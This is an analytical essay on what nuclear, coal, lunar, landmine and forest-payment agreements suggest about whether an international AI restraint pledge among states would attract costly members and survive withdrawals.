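The governments that negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017 hoped that if enough countries signed it, nuclear weapons would come to look shameful and the nuclear powers would eventually disarm. Later that year, another group of governments launched the Powering Past Coal Alliance, whose members promise to close their coal power stations and encourage others to do the same. Most early members of both coalitions had little to give up. If their example later drew in states with a lot to give up, that would be good evidence that a pledge can strengthen a norm even when it requires no sacrifice.

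### How a norm spreads

The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink gave the standard account of how norms spread among states in 1998. At first, campaigners have to win governments over one at a time. Once a critical mass of states has adopted the norm, others follow much faster, often without any campaign at home, because their leaders want to look respectable, fit in with their peers or think well of themselves. Finnemore and Sikkink call this a *norm cascade*. Eventually the norm may become so familiar that hardly anyone argues about it.

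Votes for women followed this pattern. American campaigners met at Seneca Falls in 1848, but it took until 1930 for 20 countries to adopt women's suffrage. Some 48 more did so in the next 20 years. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a cascade rarely starts before about a third of the world's countries have adopted a norm, though they admit that nobody has explained why the tipping point comes there.

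They also think it matters which states adopt the norm. *Critical states* are chiefly those without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose. Britain and France were critical to banning landmines because they produced them, while a country that neither made nor used them was not. A country can also be critical because of its moral standing, like South Africa under Nelson Mandela. A cascade requires some of the critical states to adopt the norm, but not all of them.

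By this test, the Democratic Republic of the Congo would add to the number of states behind an AI restraint pledge but would not be critical to it. The United States and China would be critical, and neither signed the Call for Control. The suffrage example is also less encouraging than it looks, because the first 20 states had all changed their own election laws, often against strong opposition, whereas a state with no chips can sign an AI pledge without changing anything.

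### What the ban treaty adds to the NPT

The treaty took effect in January 2021. Its members promise never to develop, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. Nearly all of them had already promised under the NPT not to acquire nuclear weapons, and most belong to nuclear-weapon-free zones. For these states, the main additions are a duty to help victims of nuclear weapons and a ban on encouraging anyone else to keep such weapons. Many lawyers think this ban rules out relying on a *nuclear umbrella*, meaning an ally's promise to use nuclear weapons if necessary to defend a country.

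Under the nuclear ban treaty, a country without nuclear weapons has to declare that it has none. A nuclear-armed country would have 60 days after joining to submit a plan for the "verified and irreversible elimination" of its nuclear weapons programme (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026).

By February 2023, 68 countries had ratified the treaty and another 27 had signed it, according to Mathy (2023), *Why do states commit to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons?* None of the nine nuclear-armed states had signed or ratified it, and neither had Japan, South Korea, Australia or any NATO member.

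The treaty has therefore passed the one-third mark, but no cascade has followed. In the three years and four months before it took effect, 88 countries signed or acceded. *TPNW First Review Conference 2026* (Perera, 2026) gives a total of 101 states, which probably includes those that have signed but not ratified. If so, only 13 have joined in the almost six years since. There were sympathetic states left to join, since 40 countries that voted for the treaty's adoption in 2017 had not signed by February 2023.

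### Who gives in to pressure from neighbours

Mathy tested whether countries join the ban treaty because their neighbours do. He sorted most of the world into 14 regional groups and measured the pressure on each country by the share of its group that had joined before the treaty took effect. Jamaica, for example, was under heavy pressure because nine of the other 12 members of the Caribbean Community had signed.

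Countries under such pressure consistently joined only if they already belonged to a nuclear-weapon-free zone and neither had nuclear weapons nor relied on an ally's. Of the 83 countries in this position, 70 had signed or ratified. Another 40 countries were outside any zone and had nuclear weapons or an ally's nuclear protection, and none of them had signed.

Local campaigners made no measurable difference. More than 400 of the 650 partner organisations of ICAN, the main group campaigning for the treaty, were in the United States or allied countries, but they had not persuaded any of those governments to join.

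Singapore shows that a security interest can outweigh pressure from neighbours. Every other member of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations signed the treaty, but Singapore abstained in the 2017 vote and has stayed out. It lets the American navy use its bases, and it had failed to get a clause letting each state decide whether nuclear weapons could pass through its territory.

Kazakhstan ratified the treaty although it belongs to a Russian-led alliance and has a security guarantee from Moscow. That makes it look like an exception, but it stayed in the alliance when it joined the treaty, so it is hard to say what it gave up. The treaty's other members do not seem to have objected, since a Kazakh official presided over their meeting in March 2025, according to the Arms Control Association.

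Mathy's results may also overstate the effect of pressure. Neighbours tend to have similar alliances and views on nuclear weapons, so they would often join the same treaties even if none of them cared what the others did.

### Could the treaty change what states do?

In *Will the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons affect nuclear deproliferation*, written for the research group Rethink Priorities, Luisa Rodriguez (2019) examines the treaty's legal effects and leaves its influence on opinion for later work. Rodriguez considers two ways the treaty might change behaviour. States whose policies it forbids might join and change those policies, or members might refrain from something they would otherwise have done.

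The nuclear ban treaty's prospects for new members were poor. Rodriguez counted 40 countries with policies that the treaty forbids. None had signed, and 39 had boycotted the negotiations. The other, the Netherlands, attended because its parliament insisted, and then cast the only vote against the treaty.

Few of the nuclear ban treaty's existing supporters had any obvious way to build a bomb or reason to want one. The median economy among the 79 countries that had signed or ratified the treaty by then produced about $21 billion a year, compared with $2.3 trillion among the nuclear-armed states. Of the supporters, only Kazakhstan, South Africa and Brazil had access to the material for a bomb, and supporters had fought relatively few wars with other countries.

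Rodriguez gave the following estimates for roughly the next 20 years. They are personal judgements, and the ranges are very wide.

| Outcome | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A country whose policies the treaty forbids ratifies it | 15% | 0–33% |
| The treaty stops supporters from pursuing nuclear weapons | 20% | 0–45% |
| The treaty stops supporters inside a nuclear-weapon-free zone from hosting another country's weapons | 10% | 0–33% |
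| The treaty stops supporters outside any zone from hosting them | 15% | 0–60% |
| The treaty keeps Austria out of NATO | 10% | 0–25% |
| The treaty keeps Ireland out of NATO | 20% | 0–33% |

The 20 per cent estimate for nuclear weapons programmes seems too high. The ban treaty would make the difference only for a government willing to break its NPT promise, and usually its promise under a nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty as well, but unwilling to break one more promise on the same subject. If the estimate is anywhere near right, though, a one-in-five chance of preventing even one nuclear weapons programme would far outweigh the little that the treaty's members gave up.

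Rodriguez is nevertheless pessimistic about the treaty's legal effects overall, partly because the outcomes in the table are likely to go together. A government prepared to leave the treaty to build a bomb would probably also leave it to join a nuclear alliance, so the chance of at least one outcome is not much higher than the chance of the likeliest one.

### Stigma and finance

The treaty's supporters would reply that its legal force always mattered less to them than making nuclear weapons, and the governments that rely on them, disreputable, so that politicians in those countries find the weapons harder to defend. They also hope banks and pension funds will stop investing in the companies that make the weapons. In 2018 the Dutch pension fund ABP said it would sell its holdings in such companies, even though the Dutch government had voted against the treaty.

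The nuclear powers seem to care about the stigma. The five recognised by the NPT said in a joint statement, "We will not support, sign or ratify this Treaty", and denied that it set any new norms. They would have had little reason to say so if they thought nobody would take the treaty seriously. Mathy notes that many governments under a nuclear umbrella find it awkward to reject the treaty outright, but so far none has given up an ally's protection because of this.

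Divestment has another weakness. After talking to experts, Rodriguez concluded that nuclear weapons manufacturing is profitable and that other companies would quickly replace any that left. A pension fund that sells its shares has even less effect, because somebody else buys them. Divestment would start to hurt these companies only if so many lenders and investors refused to deal with them that they had trouble raising money.

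The treaty's first review conference ended in New York on 4 December 2026. Members agreed to help communities harmed by nuclear testing but put off setting up an international trust fund, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). They have moved slowly on victim assistance, which is one of the few parts of the treaty that could cost ordinary members money, though they may also have disagreed about how the fund should work.

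### Who joined the coal alliance

The Powering Past Coal Alliance is a more promising test, because some of its members burn coal. Members pledge to close existing coal power stations and build no new ones, except plants that capture their carbon dioxide.

Jewell, Vinichenko and colleagues (2019), in *Prospects for powering past coal*, studied the alliance when it had 30 national members and 22 regional and local ones. Together they had 4.4 per cent of the world's coal power capacity. Fifteen of the 30 countries, including Fiji, Luxembourg and Switzerland, had no coal power stations to close, and Belgium had already phased out its own.

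Jewell and colleagues estimated what the pledges would achieve by comparing each country's closing date with the age at which its coal plants normally shut. British plants had been closing at an average age of 44, and the remaining ones would average 53 years old by the promised date of 2025, so most were due to close anyway. Dutch plants would average only 21 years old when they closed in 2030, and three of them had opened as recently as 2015.

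Closing coal plants early, as pledged, would avoid about 1.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050. That is roughly 0.7 per cent of the 242 billion or so tonnes that the world's existing coal plants were on course to emit over the rest of their lives. The estimate of avoided emissions ranges from 0.5 to 2.5 billion tonnes for assumed plant lifetimes of 30 to 50 years, and it halves if gas replaces the coal.

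More than 70 per cent of the saving came from four countries (Italy, the Netherlands, Israel and Canada), so equal payments to all members would mostly have gone to countries that contributed little or nothing.

Jewell and colleagues then compared the members that used coal with 55 coal-using countries that had not joined. Members depended less on coal, were richer and had more transparent governments. The study suggests that an affordable "entrance fee" may matter more to countries than "membership benefits". But the alliance offered few benefits, so the study is weak evidence of how countries would respond to a large payment.

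### How the alliance might grow, and where the coal goes

By April 2022 the alliance had 48 national members, which produced 6.1 per cent of the world's coal-fired electricity. In *Coal-exit alliance must confront freeriding sectors to propel Paris-aligned momentum*, Bi, Bauer and Jewell (2023) say this share had more than doubled since 2019. The earlier figure of 4.4 per cent measures capacity and includes regional and local members, so it is not directly comparable.

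To estimate how far the alliance might grow, Bi and colleagues linked two models. One simulates the world's energy markets, and the other uses a country's income and dependence on coal to estimate how likely it is to join. In their central case, every country with at least an even chance of joining does so. Alliance members then close their coal plants, which changes energy prices everywhere. OECD countries, which are mostly rich, decide whether to join in 2025, and the others decide in 2045.

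In this case, the alliance eventually reaches 182 members, including China, and covers 82 per cent of the coal power produced in 2020. If countries instead build many more coal plants as they recover from the COVID-19 pandemic, China stays out and the alliance covers only about 36 per cent. Bi and colleagues estimate that the chance of every country joining is about 2 per cent.

Countries in the model join because they have become richer or less dependent on coal. The number of existing members puts no pressure on them, so this growth isn't a norm cascade. Early members even tend to make later ones less likely to join, because when rich countries close their coal plants, the price of coal falls, which encourages other countries to use more of it for electricity.

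Economists call this displacement *leakage*. In the central case, for every 100 tonnes of coal that members stop burning in power stations, other users burn about 54 tonnes more. Between 85 and 90 per cent of the leakage stays inside the member countries, because the pledge covers only electricity. Their factories burn more coal, and their fuel producers turn more of it into liquid fuel for transport.

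As a result, the promise closes only about 1 per cent of the gap between current policies and the cuts in coal use needed to limit warming to 1.5°C. If the same 182 members gave up nearly all uses of coal, they would close about half of the gap. Even a much smaller alliance would close more of it with this broader promise than an almost global one would with the existing promise. These results depend on a model in which industry and transport take up a great deal of coal, and nobody knows how many countries would sign the broader promise.

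Displacement would depend on which states signed an AI pledge. A Congolese pledge would displace nothing. If Malaysia banned large training runs, foreign companies could move them to another host country. If South Korea's pledge limited only the size of a single training run, developers could spend the same computing power on improving smaller models, the same problem that Bi and colleagues found inside the coal alliance.

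### Did the cheap members bring in the costly ones?

The nuclear ban treaty offers almost no evidence that states with little to give up led states with more to give up to follow them. The coal alliance has recruited some members that had substantial coal use to give up, but probably not because of the example set by Fiji or Luxembourg.

When Germany joined the alliance in September 2019, it had about as much coal power capacity as all the existing members combined. A national commission had already recommended ending coal power by 2038, with €40 billion in aid for the affected regions. Jewell and colleagues estimated that this plan would avoid 0.6 to 1.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, so Germany alone might save as much as all the earlier members together. The alliance already existed when the commission met and may have influenced it, but the size of the aid package suggests that the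 hard part was reaching a deal with German coal regions.

South Korea joined the coal alliance in November 2025, after electing a president who had campaigned on ending coal power by 2040. Here too, domestic politics seems a more likely cause of the policy than the alliance, which mostly gave the new government a place to announce it.

The expansion of coal power has slowed more widely. The amount of planned coal capacity has fallen by 70 per cent since 2015, according to E3G's *Designing coal retirement for ambition and scale*, and the 44 gigawatts added in 2024 was the smallest annual increase in two decades. Cheaper wind and solar power, rather than a norm against coal, could explain much of this. The main problem now is Asia's young coal plants, and China, which had 46 per cent of the world's coal capacity in 2019, has not joined the alliance.

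The United States joined the coal alliance in December 2023 under President Joe Biden. Membership is a political declaration with no penalty for breaking it, and it did not restrain the Trump administration, which in 2025 ordered some coal plants to keep running past their planned closing dates.

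## The Moon Agreement and the Mine Ban Treaty: promises later withdrawn

Unlike the coal alliance, a treaty normally requires a government to give formal notice before it leaves. In January 2023, Saudi Arabia gave notice that it would leave the Moon Agreement. In the summer of 2025, five of Russia's neighbours gave notice that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty. In both cases, circumstances had changed since the governments made their promises.

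### Sharing out the Moon

The UN General Assembly's *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979), or Moon Agreement, declares the Moon and its natural resources "the common heritage of mankind". Under Article 11, no state, company or person can own any part of the Moon's surface or the minerals in it. Members may take samples and use local minerals to support their scientific missions. But when large-scale mining is about to become feasible, they must set up an international regime to govern it. That regime would share the benefits equitably among members, with special consideration for developing countries and countries that have helped explore the Moon.

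The Moon Agreement took effect in 1984 and has never had more than 18 members. The United States, the Soviet Union and China stayed out. According to *The Moon Agreement Forty Years Later* (Mayer, 2022), no country that launches its own astronauts, or plans to, has ratified it. The superpowers may never have taken it seriously. McGill University's *The Moon Agreement* quotes a declassified 1971 American memorandum, which concluded that Moscow had proposed the treaty "largely as a time consumer" to keep a UN committee busy.

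For members such as Uruguay and Lebanon, Article 11 was more a claim on other countries' future profits than a sacrifice. But the countries most likely to make those profits had not joined, so the treaty did not bind them.

### Why Saudi Arabia left

Saudi Arabia joined the Moon Agreement in July 2012, when it had no means of reaching the Moon. Listner, in *Four key points regarding Saudi Arabia’s withdrawal from the Moon Agreement*, suspects that it mainly wanted to take part in any future negotiations between governments over minerals in space.

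Ten years later, in July 2022, Saudi Arabia signed the Artemis Accords, a US-led set of non-binding principles for space exploration. The Accords treat the extraction of space resources as compatible with existing space law, which McGill's commentary interprets as meaning that signatories intend to start extraction before governments agree on any further rules. On 5 January 2023, less than six months after signing, Saudi Arabia notified the UN of its withdrawal from the Moon Agreement, the first by any country from a UN space treaty. The withdrawal took effect on 5 January 2024, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon*.

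The Saudi government gave no reason for withdrawing, and the Moon Agreement did not require one. McGill University suggests that the kingdom may have come to see the agreement as an obstacle to its space programme, that Washington may have asked it to leave, or that it may have been tidying up its treaty commitments. Listner also points to a regional rivalry with the United Arab Emirates, which had already passed a law recognising rights to space resources. Saudi Arabia could not safely do the same while it remained a member.

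Given the timing, Saudi Arabia most likely left the Moon Agreement because its ambitions in space had grown. When it signed the Artemis Accords, it linked them to its national plans for a space economy, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Signs Artemis Accords with NASA to Explore Moon and Mars*. But signing the Accords did not force it to leave the Agreement. Australia, Mexico and the Netherlands have also signed them and remain in the Agreement, and Australia has told the UN that it considers the two compatible.

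No Saudi company was about to mine the Moon in 2023, so the agreement was not yet restricting the kingdom, which probably left to keep that option open. A government that had signed a restraint pledge on AI might likewise leave when it first drew up plans for a national model, years before it had the chips to train one. Its departure would weaken the pledge but give other governments early warning of its plans.

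### What the Mine Ban Treaty requires

The Mine Ban Treaty requires much more of its members. In December 1997, 122 countries signed it in Ottawa, and it took effect in March 1999. Members promise never "under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person touches or comes near them. They must destroy their stocks within four years, apart from a few mines for training, and clear mined land within ten. They cannot opt out of individual duties when they join.

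The treaty has no permanent inspection body. Members file annual reports, which researchers for the campaign that pushed for the ban compare with other public information. Even so, 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The United States, Russia and China never joined.

### Five governments leave

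On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving. They said that the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" in the weapons they might use. Finland's prime minister announced similar plans two weeks later. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) gives the dates on which each country gave notice and ceased to be a member:

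| Country | Joined | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Three of the five armies had recently said that they could manage without anti-personnel mines. Finland's defence forces wrote in 2022 that they did not regard them as a "critical and necessary capability". In January 2024 the commander of Latvia's forces said that more modern weapons could achieve the same effect or better. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024, three months before the ministers' statement, that the country could defend itself without leaving the treaty.

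The governments may have learned something since they joined. Colonel Riku Mikkonen of the Finnish army said that one reason for leaving was information from Ukraine about how mines had affected the fighting, according to Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026). In early 2025 Washington also suggested that it might attach conditions to its promise to defend NATO allies, according to Arms Control Association's *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*. A commentary on ReliefWeb argues instead that the withdrawals were mainly a signal that these governments would use every means to defend themselves. Finland, at least, seems to want the mines as well as the signal, since it has set aside about €100 million to buy a million of them.

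### What the members had given up

Finland had a large stockpile when it joined the treaty and destroyed more than a million mines. Poland destroyed about as many. The Baltic states each had a few thousand at most, so the duty to destroy them was a very small burden. All five countries left within two months of one another, so giving up a large stockpile did not keep Finland and Poland in the treaty.

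Destroying its mines did make leaving the treaty more expensive for Finland. Mines can last more than 50 years in storage, according to Mikkonen, so some of those Finland destroyed might still have been usable. The army hopes Finnish factories will start making new ones in 2028, about two years after the country left the treaty. The Baltic states, by contrast, are in much the same position as if they had never joined.

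Even after leaving the treaty, Finland also has trouble finding a foreign supplier. Demokraatti reports that most of Finland's partner countries are still members and so can't make or sell the mines. The long-standing non-members with which Finland has traded military equipment include the United States, South Korea and Israel. The army is therefore looking to about half a dozen Finnish companies that could make the mines.

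This is good evidence that a pledge can hinder a state outside it, but the pledge has to come from countries with arms industries. A promise by Fiji not to export mines would make no difference to Finland. With AI, the equivalent would be a promise from a host state such as Malaysia not to let outsiders use its data centres for very large training runs. A state that left the agreement would then have fewer places to rent computing power.

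### Did the promise hold only while it cost nothing?

Tamar Gabelnick, director of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, accused the five governments of "remarkably bad faith" (quoted in Mines Action Canada, 2025). She argued that the treaty exists to limit how states fight, so it makes no sense to leave just as a war becomes conceivable. Until 2025, all five had voted for the annual UN resolution supporting the treaty and had condemned Russia for using mines in Ukraine.

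Geography supports Gabelnick's criticism. Five of the six NATO members that share a land border with Russia have left the treaty. The sixth, Norway, remains and was among the countries that publicly expressed concern about the withdrawals. But the five decisions were linked. Four of the governments made a joint recommendation to leave and the fifth followed quickly, which probably made leaving less embarrassing for each of them.

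Still, all five countries kept the promise for more than three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 before giving notice of withdrawal. Finland and Poland had also given up large stockpiles to join, which a government would hardly do if it did not take the treaty seriously.

The treaty has done badly among the members with the strongest reasons to want mines. It delayed their rearmament and made it more expensive, but did not prevent it. Supporters can also point out that about 97 per cent of all members have stayed, a number Global Rift put at 162 in December 2026. But most of those countries don't fear an invasion, so their membership is as weak a test as the NPT membership of a country that never wanted a bomb.

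The treaty's influence on the United States is harder to judge. According to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026), the United States never joined, but it made no new anti-personnel mines, used them only once after the treaty took effect (in Afghanistan in 2002), and exported none until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. The treaty cannot fully explain this restraint, because the American freeze on exports began in 1992, five years before countries signed it. In December 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a new policy that would let American forces use such mines anywhere in the world.

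Finland's withdrawal has also drawn attention to President Stubb's role in launching the Call for Control. He defended the withdrawal by pointing to Russia, which never joined the mine ban. *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push* (Zaghloul, 2026) argues that the same reasoning could undo limits on AI if a dangerous rival stayed outside them. The Call didn't ask Finland to give up anything, so the two positions are not yet inconsistent. But a country that signed a restraint pledge would have the same excuse for leaving if the United States or China refused to join.

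### How the other members responded

At least 22 members, the African Group, the International Committee of the Red Cross and the UN secretary-general expressed concern. Campaigners delivered a petition with more than 80,000 signatures, and 101 Nobel laureates issued a statement about the growing danger to civilians, but none of the five governments reversed its decision.

When the members met in Geneva in December 2025, their final report expressed "regret" and called the withdrawals a setback, but contained no sanctions. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that the wording was too weak.

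The members were firmer with Ukraine, which told the UN in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and the Geneva meeting declared that Ukraine's obligations continued. Abramson calls Ukraine's move even more controversial than the withdrawals. Ukraine, which was under invasion, could not follow the rules for leaving. The five countries that withdrew were at peace and had followed those rules, so the members only expressed regret.

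### What the exit rules did

Treaties differ in how easily they let a member go:

| Treaty | Notice | Must the member give reasons? | If the member is at war when the notice ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon Agreement | 12 months | No | No special rule |
| Mine Ban Treaty | Six months | Yes, a full explanation | It stays in until the war is over |
| NPT | Three months | Yes, the extraordinary events behind the decision | No special rule |
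| Nuclear ban treaty | 12 months | Yes, the extraordinary events behind the decision | It stays in until it is no longer at war |

Neither Saudi Arabia nor the five European countries reconsidered during the notice period, but the wait did delay them. Finland's army began preparing to buy mines only when the withdrawal took effect in January 2026, because members of the Mine Ban Treaty may not acquire or produce them. Saudi Arabia was likewise bound by the Moon Agreement until its withdrawal took effect, so Listner thinks it might have broken the agreement if it had passed a law on space resources before January 2024.

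A notice period delays a departing member less if the treaty lets members do most of the preparation before they leave. The NPT allows them to enrich uranium under inspection, so a member can legally come quite close to a bomb and then give three months' notice. North Korea already had plutonium when it announced its departure. A restraint pledge that banned only large training runs would have the same weakness. A government could build the data centre as a member, give notice, and start training on the day it left. To be useful, the pledge would have to restrict large data centres as well, or require notice at least as long as it takes to build one.

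The Mine Ban Treaty's rule against leaving during a war may have backfired. The rule is meant to keep members in the treaty when they are most tempted to use mines, but it also means that a government that fears war has to leave while it is still at peace. When Finland's prime minister announced his country's withdrawal, he said that it faced no immediate military threat but that leaving would let it prepare. Ukraine was already at war and had missed its chance to leave. If an AI agreement barred members from leaving during a crisis, nervous governments might similarly leave at the first sign of one.

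The duty to explain a withdrawal mainly helped the critics, who could compare the reasons the five governments gave with what their own generals had said shortly before, whereas they can only guess at Saudi Arabia's motives. But no court or committee can reject a member's explanation, so a government that doesn't mind criticism can leave anyway.

None of the six countries lost much by leaving. Saudi Arabia gave up its claim to a share of lunar profits under a regime that nobody had set up. The five European countries lost their votes at the treaty's meetings but stayed in NATO and kept their access to the EU single market. A state that left the NPT would have more to lose, such as its access to foreign reactors. If an AI agreement gave its members no continuing benefit, leaving it would probably be as easy as leaving the Moon Agreement.

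## Norway's payments to Guyana: buying restraint that might have happened anyway

In November 2009 Norway offered Guyana up to $250 million over five years, with a payment each year that Guyana continued to keep its promise of low deforestation. Guyana, a South American country nearly the size of Britain, still had forest on about 85 per cent of its land and was clearing very little of it. The deal was one of the first under REDD+, a UN framework in which rich countries pay developing countries to protect their forests and so reduce carbon emissions.

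Norway paid only after Guyana had met its targets for the previous year, which was unusual at the time. But Guyana might have met those targets without the money.

### How the two governments set the baseline

Guyana's earnings depended on a *baseline*, the rate of deforestation that the two governments treated as normal. Each year they compared the actual rate with the baseline and counted the difference as forest saved.

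Measured against the obvious baseline, its own past rate of deforestation, Guyana would have had almost nothing to sell because it was clearing so little forest. In *No Forest Left Behind*, da Fonseca, Rodriguez and colleagues (2007) had warned that countries like this held 18 per cent of tropical forest carbon and would earn nothing by leaving it there. Clearing that stopped elsewhere might also move to these countries. Da Fonseca and colleagues proposed "preventive credits", which a country would lose if its deforestation rose.

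Norway and Guyana adopted a version of this idea. They took the average of Guyana's own rate, which they estimated at 0.3 per cent of its forest a year, and the rate for tropical countries that were losing forest, 0.6 per cent. This gave a baseline of 0.45 per cent. The Governments of Guyana and Norway's *Joint Concept Note on REDD+ cooperation between Guyana and Norway* (2009) works through an example:

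1. If Guyana lost 0.3 per cent of its forest in 2009, it would be 0.15 percentage points below the baseline.
2. On 15 million hectares of forest, that is 22,500 hectares saved.
3. At an assumed 367 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare, Guyana would have avoided 8,257,500 tonnes of emissions.
4. At $5 a tonne, this would be worth $41,287,500.

The governments estimated that Guyana was already clearing forest at the 0.3 per cent rate used in the example, so it could have earned $41 million by carrying on as before.

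Even that estimate was about ten times too high, as better data put Guyana's average deforestation rate for 2000 to 2009 at 0.03 per cent. Global Witness, in *Guyana sees three-fold increase in deforestation despite landmark deal*, called the baseline unrealistically high and asked for one that reflected Guyana's real history. In March 2011 the governments lowered it to 0.275 per cent. According to the Government of Guyana's *Guyana's Proposal for Reference Level for REDD+* (2015), this was the midpoint between Guyana's 0.03 per cent and an average of 0.52 per cent for developing countries.

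The new baseline was still nine times Guyana's earlier rate. The table applies the formula to the country's 18.5 million hectares of forest, before any deductions:

| Forest lost in a year | Hectares counted as saved | Value at $5 a tonne |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (average for 2000–2009) | 45,325 | $83 million |
| 0.056% (rate in 2010) | 40,515 | $74 million |
| 0.079% (rate in 2012) | 36,260 | $67 million |
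| 0.275% (the baseline) | 0 | 0 |

With a deforestation baseline of 0.03 per cent, Guyana would have earned nothing in 2010 or 2012, because it cleared a larger share of its forest than that in both years. According to the revised agreement, quoted in Kaieteur News (2011), the formula alone would leave Guyana "eligible for significant payments even if it were to increase its deforestation".

The governments therefore added a ceiling. Guyana would get full payment only if its deforestation rate stayed at or below the 2010 level of 0.056 per cent. The payment would shrink above that rate and stop at 0.1 per cent, as a Norwegian official explained in Stabroek News' *Stricter deforestation limits set in revised Norway deal* (2011).

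The generous baseline made the deal attractive to Guyana, but the ceiling gave it a much stronger incentive to limit clearing than the carbon price did. At $5 a tonne, clearing one more hectare would cost Guyana about $1,800. But the gap between 0.056 and 0.1 per cent is only about 8,000 hectares, and clearing that much would cost it the whole payment for the year. If the payment was $50 million, a fifth of the maximum, that would be an average of about $6,000 a hectare.

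### A formula designed for every country

Setting a baseline at the average of a national and an international rate makes more sense if all countries take part. Suppose there are only two countries, with equal areas of forest. One loses 0.03 per cent a year and the other 1.01 per cent, so the international average is 0.52 per cent. The formula gives the first country a baseline of 0.275 per cent and the second 0.765 per cent. If neither changes its behaviour, the first earns a credit of 0.245 percentage points and the second falls short by the same amount, so a scheme that counted both would not pay for imaginary savings overall.

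Norway applied the formula to Guyana alone. Guyana received the generous baseline meant for a country with little deforestation, but no heavy deforester accepted the strict baseline meant to balance it. A heavy deforester would have little reason to volunteer, since in this example it would have to cut its clearing by about a quarter before it earned anything. The Guyanese and Norwegian governments knew about the problem and presented the ceiling as a temporary substitute for a global system.

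### Did the payments save any forest?

Paying a country to protect its forests can be worthwhile even if deforestation rises, as long as it would have risen more without the money. Small-scale gold mining causes more than four-fifths of Guyana's deforestation, and the price of gold rose steeply after the 2008 financial crisis. Without the payments, miners responding to the higher price might have cleared much more forest.

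Roopsind, Sohngen and Brandt (2019), in *Evidence That a National REDD+ Program Reduces Tree Cover Loss*, tried to estimate how much more tree cover Guyana would have lost without Norway's payments. They built a "synthetic Guyana" from other countries with large forests and little deforestation, including Suriname and Gabon, and also took account of mining profits, farming and population. Researchers using this method look for a mixture of countries that resembles the real one before a policy begins, then attribute any later difference between the two to the policy.

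Roopsind and colleagues estimated that Guyana lost 35 per cent less tree cover from 2010 to 2015 than it would have without the deal, avoiding 12.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. They concluded that the payments had achieved additionality.

That result supports the programme but not its baseline. Stabroek News (2014) reported that Norway valued Guyana's avoided emissions for 2012 at $66.5 million before deductions. At $5 a tonne, that is 13.3 million tonnes, so the formula credited Guyana with more avoided emissions in one year than Roopsind and colleagues found in six. Applied to the official deforestation rates for all six years, the formula gives about 87 million tonnes, so only about one in seven credited tonnes would have been additional.

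The agreement capped Norway's total payment, so Norway did not pay for every credited tonne. It had paid about $150 million by the end of 2016, according to the Norwegian Ministry of the Environment's *Guyana*. That is about $12 for each of the 12.8 million tonnes really avoided, and the full $250 million would be almost $20 a tonne. Both prices are well above the official $5 but not absurd. Gosnell, Dickson and colleagues estimate in *The REDD+ framework for reducing deforestation and mitigating climate change* that most REDD+ reductions over the following decade would cost between $6 and $62 a tonne. A deal can still be reasonable value when a lot of the restraint it pays for would have happened anyway, if the price is low enough.

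### How far to trust synthetic Guyana

The estimate of 12.8 million tonnes depends on how well the comparison matches Guyana. Tim Laing, an economist who has studied the programme, praised the method in Mongabay's *Guyana refutes findings that deforestation skyrocketed after REDD payments stopped* (2019) but doubted that it had captured what drives forest loss. For example, newer techniques let miners extract more gold from less land. If Guyana's miners adopted these techniques faster than miners in the comparison countries, the estimate would count the forest spared as an effect of Norway's payments.

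*Gold-rush in a forested El Dorado* found a strong link between gold prices and deforestation across Guyana, Suriname, French Guiana and a neighbouring Brazilian state, but the response varied with each country's politics. A mixture of other countries may therefore be a poor guide to how Guyana would have responded to the same price.

Laing also questioned how the payments could have worked, since Guyana had spent little of the money at home during the programme. About $80 million went into an account for a hydropower dam that was never built, and few payments reached the indigenous communities that control about 15 per cent of the land. Gosnell and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which paying people to leave trees standing cut forest loss by 88 per cent among those who enrolled. In Guyana, however, the money went to the state, while miners did most of the clearing.

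The government could still have restrained the miners because it wanted the next payment. Roopsind credits better monitoring and forest governance, which Norway's money helped build. This is plausible, but the study measures forest loss and does not show which rules or inspections reduced it.

Some mining may also have moved across the border to Suriname, but Roopsind and colleagues found no satisfactory way to measure this. It would bias their result in two ways. Each hectare that miners cleared in Suriname instead of Guyana would cancel some of the real saving, and it would also raise forest loss in synthetic Guyana, the comparison country, which is partly made up of Suriname.

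### What happened when the payments ended

In the study's satellite data, Guyana's loss of tree cover more than doubled after 2015 and overtook that of synthetic Guyana in 2016. Roopsind suspected that the end of the payments was partly responsible. If so, the increase would be good evidence that the payments had been limiting deforestation.

The official figures show no such jump. Kaieteur News (2019) published deforestation rates from Guyana's forestry commission of 0.065 per cent in 2014, 0.050 per cent for 2015 and 2016 together, and 0.048 per cent in 2017. The commission uses sharper satellite images than the study did, and tries to separate clearing by people from trees lost to storms or drought. Norwegian officials pointed out that forests across South America were damaged in 2016 by a severe El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that brings drought to much of the region. The study's data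 source also shows losses falling back in 2018, with no new payments that would explain it.

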